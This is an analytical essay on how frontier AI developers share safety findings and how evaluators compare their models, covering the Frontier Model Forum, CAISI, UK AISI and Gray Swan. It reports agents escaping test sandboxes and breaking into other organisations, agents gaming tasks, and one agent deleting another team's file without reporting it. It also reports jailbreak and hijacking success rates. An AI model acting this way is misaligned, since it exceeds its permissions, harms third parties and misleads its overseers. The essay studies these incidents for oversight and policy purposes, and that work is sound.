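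The May issue brief went further, claiming that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. When Meserole testified to Congress in June, he confirmed that all six members were party to the agreement and that the channel covered CBRN threats as well as cyber risks. He did not say how many items they had exchanged or name any safeguard changed as a result.

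Even the most specific claims are therefore hard to assess. The February statement would be true even if one company had supplied most of the material and the others very little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, had concluded in its November 2025 assessment of AI companies that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The Forum's later publications explain what recipients may do with an item, but not how often members send one or how quickly recipients act on it.

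The Frontier Model Forum could publish the number of items in each category, the number of members that contributed, and the typical time between discovery and sharing without revealing any jailbreaks. In May it promised more updates "over the coming months", but on 10 September the latest item in its news list was still the February update.

The best-documented use of the channel is to detect adversarial distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers without its developer's permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose. Meserole told Congress that distillation passes on the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards, which is a safety concern. But the three companies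 also have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models, so their cooperation on distillation is weak evidence that they would share a finding whose disclosure would embarrass or harm them.

### Reasons to hold back

In the May brief, the Forum acknowledged that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also identified legal uncertainty as a problem.

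US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A warning about a jailbreak is fairly easy to defend because it helps each company protect its own product. A warning about capabilities of concern is harder to defend because it may describe an unreleased model. If one company warned that its next model could write working attacks on industrial equipment and all six then delayed similar features, a regulator might suspect that they had agreed to the delay. Meserole said that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable, which is understandable because it involves competitors working together against other competitors.

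Trade secrets are another concern, because a useful report on a jailbreak may have to explain which safeguard failed and therefore how it works. In the United States, a company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement helps, but the company still has to trust the staff of five competitors to honor it.

A written warning also creates a record. If someone later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the victims' lawyers could use the warning to show that the company knew about the flaw and kept selling the model. A recipient takes on some of the same risk, because after reading the warning it can no longer say it didn't know about the flaw.

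Even without these legal problems, a company could gain by receiving information and giving none. Suppose a company needs two weeks of staff time to prepare a finding for sharing, and each of the other five members saves one week by receiving it. If all six share one finding a year, each spends two weeks and saves five. A company that shares nothing still saves five weeks and spends none. The others might stop sharing with it if they noticed, but they can't see what it withholds. With only six members, long silence from a company with a large testing team would probably attract attention, but the others would still find it hard to prove that the company was holding anything back.

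A case from June 2026 may have made companies more cautious about telling one another what they find. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 soon after its release on 9 June. Amazon, a fellow member of the Forum and one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary. The next day the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. An Anthropic source told Axios that when the government first called to demand this, it gave no details of the threat.

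Herrera and Nolan don't mention the Forum's channel. Its rules on using shared information probably wouldn't have restrained Amazon, because Amazon found the flaw itself in a public product. Governments also have good reason to want to hear about a dangerous jailbreak. But the case showed every developer that a government order against its product can follow a private warning within days.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could get the same results with other available models. If so, the companies behind those models needed the information too. There is no public account of whether they received it.

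### How cybersecurity companies do it

Meserole presented the Forum's channel as a complement to cybersecurity's information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), in which companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, warn each other about attacks. American companies began to set up these centres in the late 1990s. Information sharing and analysis organisations (ISAOs) work similarly but can include companies from different sectors. Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen such existing channels before creating new ones.

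The Forum has copied the basic idea of a trusted group with confidentiality rules, but its members have more to lose by sharing. A bank that warns other banks about a fraudulent email or a malicious internet address is usually describing an outside attacker and reveals little about its own products, while a Forum member that shares a jailbreak discloses a flaw in one of its own.

Anonymity also works better in a large group. If a centre with hundreds of members removes a bank's name from a report, readers have little idea who sent it. In the Forum, each recipient would know that the report came from one of five other companies, and the technical details might well reveal which.

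Many cybersecurity centres use a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely recipients may share each item of information. A red item is only for the individuals who receive it, while a green one may circulate in the wider security community. The Forum's published rules cover what recipients may do with information but include little about whom they may tell.

Cybersecurity sharing also has firmer legal support. In 2015 Congress protected American companies from antitrust and other lawsuits when they exchanged technical signs of cyberattacks under certain conditions. That protection fits a report about someone breaking into a developer's servers much better than one about a user persuading a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, because in the second case nobody has broken into a computer. This is probably one reason Meserole wants clearer guidance.

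### Who else hears about it

The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments and civil society, but so far it has built a channel only for its own members. In February 2026 it planned to create channels for governments "as needed", and in May it was still exploring what it might appropriately share with them. The Forum does not appear to have a regular way to send its members' findings to CAISI or UK AISI.

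Governments can learn of a finding in other ways. Meserole says many developers have their own voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI, so the company in the example above could report its jailbreak directly. An institute could also discover the weakness in its own tests. But if each company tells the government only about its own models, officials may not realise that one technique defeats several of them, even when all six companies know it.

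Some of this separation is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, often because a law requires it. In slides for a NIST workshop in May, the Forum stated that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It argues that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can trigger a duty to report. This argument is reasonable when applied to near misses and early suspicions, but less convincing for a working jailbreak that affects every major model, because governments may have to warn the organisations that attackers could target.

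The sharing also leaves out developers that aren't Forum members. The February update announced plans for a trial with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and the May brief described expansion as ongoing. There is no public sign that xAI or any Chinese developer has joined. The developers that reportedly share information on distillation treat some Chinese companies as a threat, and export control law could make it risky to send those companies technical warnings. Warnings would also be less useful to developers that release their weights, as several Chinese ones do, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals without a jailbreak.

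Independent researchers also have difficulty reporting what they find to developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many developers. Even FAR.AI, with its contacts, finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act. A researcher whose technique works on six companies' models may have to contact each company separately. The Forum could collect such reports and pass them to all its members, but it has not announced a service that does this.

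### The breaches of summer 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during cybersecurity tests were well suited to sharing through the Forum's channel, because the agreement lists model autonomy among the capabilities of concern and other developers were running similar tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous agent has entered its systems |
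| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, its testing partner, and contacts the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |

The date of Hugging Face's disclosure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and the rest comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

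There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic warned the other members through the Forum before going public, though they may have, since the channel is confidential. But Anthropic says it began its review in response to the incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. If OpenAI had sent a private warning several days earlier, Anthropic would probably have started sooner. In late July, AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, a commentary from an American think tank, noted that OpenAI still hadn't said when it first learned of the breach. Without that date, outsiders can't work out how long a warning might have taken.

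Anthropic couldn't have warned anyone about its own incidents in April, because it didn't know about them until July. It then took six days to publish what it had found. Other developers had reason to want the news sooner. The incidents happened in or around Irregular's test environments, where a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. Irregular also tests models for other developers, who may have needed to check for the same mistake. Irregular could have told them itself after 27 July, but there is no public record of whether it did.

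Public disclosure, by contrast, had a clear effect. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found break-ins that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing details publicly and said it had used them to build simulations for studying how such behaviour arises. It also published the practices it now asks outside testers to follow. AISI also disclosed its July incident "so others can learn". xAI, Chinese developers and anyone else who runs such tests could read these publications.

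Publication has limits too. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others for now to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. A confidential channel could have let Anthropic share more of the transcripts with other developers' security teams.

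## Comparing models from different developers

Hospitals and regulators need cross-developer testing to learn whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's, because they can't judge that from a warning about a jailbreak. CAISI, UK AISI and the security startup Gray Swan have all done such testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The published results are good enough to show that leading Chinese models trail the best American ones in ability, but they are much less reliable for ranking the American developers.

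### What a fair comparison requires

Testers have to give every model the same tasks, preferably ones that its developer didn't choose. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on benchmarks that the centre had committed to in advance, some of them private, and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of scores may be accurate, because several tests on which V4 Pro did badly were not in DeepSeek's report.

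Another advantage of private tasks is that a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

Testers also need to put equal effort into elicitation, but that can mean giving every model the same prompt or finding the best prompt for each. For the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. GPT-5.5's scores match those CAISI published two months earlier, so the other models probably didn't get this prompt. The choice is consistent with the International Network's guidance. But the best and worst models on each of these tests were less than five points apart, so the prompt could easily have changed their order.

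The same token limit can also cost different amounts with different models. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated corporate network. At advertised prices, such an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Equal token limits are reasonable for comparing models' capabilities, but equal spending limits would be better for judging which model a poorly funded criminal could do more with.

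Unequal access can make part of a comparison impossible. When AISI studied whether models reason about cheating before they cheat, it left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

Safeguards have to be comparable too, and the right set-up depends on what the test is meant to measure. In its tests of ability, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models but left their trained refusals in place. In its tests of safeguards, it used the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, as anyone who downloads the model can do. This fairly tests what a person trying to misuse each model would face, but not how well the companies train their models to refuse, because only the American models could have had filters as well.

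### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. If the tasks are a random sample of those that matter, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n tasks each is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% on 100 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. The measured difference is only 10 points, so the test does not distinguish the models. B could be slightly better than A and have scored lower by chance. With 1,000 tasks each and the same scores, the margin falls to about 4 points, and the test does distinguish them.

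This formula treats the two results as independent, but testers who give both models the same tasks can often get a smaller margin of error by comparing results task by task. Suppose A and B both solve the same 48 tasks, A solves another 12, and B solves another 2. The scores are still 60 and 50, but the models' results differ on only 14 tasks. The margin shrinks to about 7 points, which is less than the 10-point gap, so testers can tell the models apart. If the models had solved only 30 tasks in common, the margin would have stayed at about 14. Readers can't calculate this margin from total scores, which is a good reason for testers to publish results for each task, or at least the margin for the difference.

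Running the same 100 tasks ten times is not equivalent to running 1,000 different ones, because repetition reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but doesn't show whether another 100 tasks would have favoured B. The right margin therefore depends on whether the tester wants to know how the models do on these particular tasks or on tasks of this kind. NIST AI 800-3, a report on evaluation statistics that NIST lists among the centre's publications, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results.

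### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre ran three DeepSeek models, three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The main findings were:

- On software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
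- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

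The gap on jailbreaks is too large to be due to chance. The cost finding is weaker because it depends on which American model CAISI chose for the comparison.

CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models. In November 2025, CAISI found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 followed in 2026. To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI adapts item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate both the ability of students and the difficulty of questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

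P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

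The method lets CAISI combine easy and hard tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking could get the same overall score as one with the opposite strengths, though the second is much more worrying. The claim that V4 Pro was about eight months behind also depends on the trend line CAISI drew through the scores of earlier American models. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on its main hacking benchmark from only some of the tasks.

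The separate scores in the GLM-5.2 assessment are more informative. They also let readers compare OpenAI and Anthropic, although that was not the report's purpose.

| Test, July 2026 (% score) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: capture the flag | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
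| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025: school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ranked in opposite orders on the two hacking tests. GPT-5.5 was 4.9 points ahead on the capture-the-flag tasks, but the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 7.6 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better. Mythos Preview was 16.5 points ahead on ExploitBench, so it was probably better at writing attacks, though not necessarily at hacking in general. The mathematics test barely distinguishes any of the five models.

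The margins in CAISI's report are easy to misread. The report gives GLM-5.2's capture-the-flag score as 39.3 ± 2.9, for example, but with 285 tasks, 2.9 points is the standard error, about half the 95% margin. The nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is therefore only just larger than the 95% margin for the difference, about eight points.

The margins of error for ExploitBench are probably too small. The test has 41 flaws, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and a model can reach up to 16 milestones on each. CAISI reports a standard error of about one point, which is roughly what it would get by running the test three times and treating the nearly 2,000 results as independent. But the results for a single flaw are closely related, because a model that can't crash the program is unlikely to take control of it. If CAISI calculated the error this way, a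 different set of 41 flaws could change the scores by much more than the reported error.

A second test of GLM-5.2 gives some idea of this uncertainty. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, up from 21.4% two weeks earlier, without explaining the difference. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 scored 32%, so the gap between GLM-5.2's two scores is too small to change which model ranks higher.

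Unlike the two institutes' joint reports of 2024, the Kimi K3 assessment covered a model that was already available, though Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests had finished it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

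This is strong evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, but the text refers to the American models as a group, so readers can't tell which developers' models reached step 28.5. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models use a wider range of tasks. UK AISI and CAISI said the results were preliminary and that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited the tests they could run.

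CAISI's mandate helps explain what it compares. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing American and adversary systems among the centre's tasks, but not ranking American companies. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI, but neither company's models appear in the score tables for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

Politics is another reason to treat these comparisons with caution. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is under his authority and may feel pressure to find American models ahead. But it has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the 31 public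 hijacking attacks it tried worked on agents built on GLM-5.2.

### UK AISI's comparisons

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 describes how abilities and safeguards have changed across the field but doesn't name the systems it covers. It reports that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, but not which company's safeguards lasted longest. This makes it less useful to customers and to competitors that want to know how they rank. But anonymity probably makes it easier for developers to cooperate, since they depend less on the institute's discretion about bad results.

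UK AISI has since become more open about names. Its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models names the models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at a cyber range called The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in most of 2025.

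CAISI and UK AISI used different tasks, but CAISI's hacking benchmarks also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. This agreement makes the finding more convincing than either test alone, because a fault in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain both results.

Only eight of UK AISI's 70 short tasks are at expert level, so the test is not very sensitive to differences between the strongest models. The institute also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it didn't look for the best way to use each one. It considers the cyber range result weaker than the short task result because there are fewer ranges than tasks. When a model gets stuck on a range, the score alone doesn't show whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

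The study of cheating also names OpenAI and Anthropic models. AISI found no consistent relationship between how capable models were and how often they cheated, and attributed the differences mainly to how developers train their models. That suggests developers can reduce cheating, which makes comparing them worthwhile. But if AISI's automated monitor detects one model's style of cheating more reliably than another's, the ranking could be wrong even if every detected case is genuine.

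### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results together in late August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the underlying models behaved.

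Anthropic mostly used simulated situations in which a model could help a user cause harm, flatter the user or resist human control. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own Claude models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks, which the Claude models resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

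These results are credible partly because each company published some that reflected badly on its own models. But the comparison was uneven, because each company wrote and scored its own tests and knew far more about how to run its own models than the other's. A test that Anthropic developed while training Claude might detect faults that Anthropic already knew about and might already have corrected in training. Both companies cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison.

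The exercise also came too late to inform decisions about release, because all the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. Still, the exercise showed that two direct competitors could give each other special access to their models, test them for dangerous behaviour and publish the results without naming a winner. Both companies were members of the Forum, but they arranged it between themselves.

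### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the tasks private. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, two of the risks that matter most to the Forum, each cover 54 models. On the biological test, a single attack got past OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time.

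The tracker's best-known result is about agents cheating on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan calls reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

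| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These are eight of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested for cheating. The figures for Anthropic's models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates.

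The difference between the top and bottom of the table is convincing, but the order near the top is not. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are 3.3 points apart, which is less than the equivalent of one scenario. If Gray Swan had included one more scenario in which OpenAI's models tend to cheat, the order could have been different. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, are the equivalent of more than 15 scenarios apart.

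Even the bottom two places are uncertain. Grok 4.7 is only 12 points better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the 95% margin for Gemini 3.8 Flash's score is about 19 points in either direction if the model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, since repeated runs would then add no information. The actual margin is probably somewhat smaller, because a model may cheat in some runs of a scenario and not others.

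The results also don't support a simple ranking of companies. Google's three models in the table score from 8.0% to 62.8%, a much larger gap than the one between Gemini 4 Neon and the best OpenAI model. A customer choosing a model should look at that model's score, not the developer's reputation. The tester's choice of models also affects the comparison, because a developer with several cheap, fast models in the ranking may look worse than one that offers only its strongest.

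Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't easily judge whether each one measures cheating. An agent that deletes another team's file might be taking a shortcut, or it might have misunderstood who owned the file. Both are dangerous, but a developer would fix them differently.

Gray Swan has business interests of its own, whereas a government institute doesn't sell products to the companies it tests. Gray Swan's results include a rating for its own product, Cygnet, combined with an Nvidia model. Its change log for 2 December also lists a "Meta credit" on the cheating test, which may mean that Meta, itself a developer, contributed to the test. The company has an independence policy and a way to report errors, and these interests don't show that it favoured anyone.

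Gray Swan also runs public contests in which thousands of people try to break models without knowing which model they are attacking. In a contest with UK AISI in the spring of 2025, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Hiding the names prevents attackers from concentrating on a company they dislike or copying a known jailbreak for a particular product. In the contest of November 2026, the attack success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. With millions of attempts, chance has little effect on these rates, but contestants choose where to focus their effort, so a model that attracts the best attackers may look weaker than an equally robust one that beginners try.

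### Why the Forum has published no comparison

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published no issue briefs or technical reports that set out to compare its members' models. The jailbreak rating framework that followed in November offers a common scale but doesn't rank companies. There is little public evidence about why, but the members have several reasons to avoid such a comparison.

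A ranking would embarrass the member that came last, which would have helped pay for it. After Gray Swan's results came out, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. If the Forum had run the test, Google would have been funding publicity for two of its main competitors. Lawyers could also cite a poor score if someone later used the model to cause harm.

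A high score can be just as unwelcome when the test measures dangerous ability. A published ranking that places a developer's model first at hacking could draw the attention of criminals and of governments considering restrictions like the American export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The members would also have to agree on a test. They have not had to so far, because the Forum's guidance lets each developer choose its own benchmarks and passing scores. Any choice of tasks, prompts and budgets would favour some developers over others, and the board that would have to settle disputes consists of company representatives.

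Competition law is a less convincing obstacle to comparing models than to confidential sharing. The Forum could limit a comparison to released models and publish all the results at once, so that no member learned anything about another's plans. It could also leave out the names, as UK AISI did in its Trends Report, though with only six members, people would soon guess which results belonged to whom. The Forum might do better to pay an outside tester and agree in advance to publish whatever the tester found. Members that expected to do badly would still have a reason to object.

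### Which developers each venue covers

Gray Swan can test any model it can buy access to or download. The Forum and the institutes' early testing depend on companies agreeing to take part, and each covers a different group of companies. The table lists the five CAISI agreements that NIST and Axios reported in May 2026. "None known" means that UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a test of that developer's models.

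| Developer | Forum member | CAISI agreement | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Before release |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Before release, with exceptions |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Before release |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Amazon | Yes | None announced | None known |
| Meta | Yes | None announced | After release, in a joint exercise |
| xAI | No | Yes | None known |
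| DeepSeek | No | No, but tested after release | After release |
| Z.ai | No | No, but tested after release | After release |
| Moonshot AI | No | No, but tested after release | After launch, jointly with CAISI |
| Mistral | No | None announced | After release, in a joint exercise |
| Nvidia | No | None announced | None known |

The most recent example for OpenAI is UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports tests done before the model's public release and compares GPT-6 Astra only with earlier OpenAI models. It therefore doesn't show whether a competitor's model would have done better. Anthropic's exceptions include Mythos 5.1, which it released to selected organisations without first submitting it to the institute. Google said in November 2025 that it had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3.

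The most conspicuous gap is that Amazon and Meta, both Forum members, have not announced agreements that would let CAISI test their models before release. That may change. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended a meeting with President Trump in September 2026 that led to a voluntary safety pact. CAISI does not appear to have named Meta as a partner since. xAI, by contrast, has agreed to government testing but has no access to the Forum's channel for warnings.

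Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in all three columns as willing participants. As far as is publicly known, CAISI would need new agreements with Amazon, Meta and Nvidia before it could compare unreleased models from all eight American developers in the table. UK AISI does not appear to have published early tests of models from those three, Microsoft or xAI. After release, either institute could test the closed models as a paying customer, though with the developers' safeguards in place. The institutes could test open-weight models from Mistral, Nvidia and the Chinese developers more thoroughly, but by then anyone else could download those models.

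## What happens to the results

Anyone who can buy access to a released model can repeat a comparison and publish the scores. When an institute tests a model before its release, the results go to the developer and to other parts of the government, and the public may never see them. The developer usually decides what to do about bad results, but in June 2026 the US government took two models off the market within hours of sending a letter.

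### Who learns of a finding

Testers normally report results to the developer first, because nobody else can fix the model. NIST said CAISI's agreements with developers support "driving voluntary product improvements". The agreements are also meant to help the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. Engineers need the exact text of a successful attack, while an official may only want to know whether the model is more dangerous than the last one.

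A developer may not learn everything about its own model if the test is classified. In a June 2026 letter, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote that the president's executive order on testing lets the director of the NSA decide when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A company could therefore find out that its model counts as a covered frontier model without learning which hacking tasks the model had completed. Withholding those details protects the tasks but makes the result harder for the company to act on.

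Developers have promised to tell the government more in return. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, letting them test the safeguards it builds in response, and sending them its reports on attackers before publication.

A foreign institute may learn less. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It covered models the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not always excluded UK AISI from testing before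 release, since the institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before that model's release in June.

The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This restored the earlier arrangement, but the episode showed that the arrangement is vulnerable because UK AISI relies on American companies, which have strong reasons to do what their own government asks.

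### The developer's account and the institute's

The public can learn about a test from the institute or from the developer, usually in its system card. Their accounts differ a good deal in detail.

| Model tested | Account by | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Success rates, number of attempts, token limits, defences missing from the test |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours and could not verify the final fix |
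| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Testing with partners, including both institutes, took 5,000 hours |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | CAISI agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |

A developer writes its own system card, so it can choose which outside findings to include and how to describe them. It may still include unfavorable ones, as OpenAI did in its account of GPT-5.5.

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) takes the figure of 5,000 hours from OpenAI's account of the GPT-5 launch. The figure measures effort and doesn't show what the testers found. Anthropic similarly said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". That total doesn't show how much time UK AISI spent on the model.

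The statement about CAISI is the least informative of the four. Anthropic published it on 30 June without any figures, three weeks after the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. CAISI may well have held the opinion Anthropic attributed to it. But it doesn't appear to have published its own assessment of Fable 5's safeguards, so outsiders can't see how many attacks it tried or whether it added any reservations.

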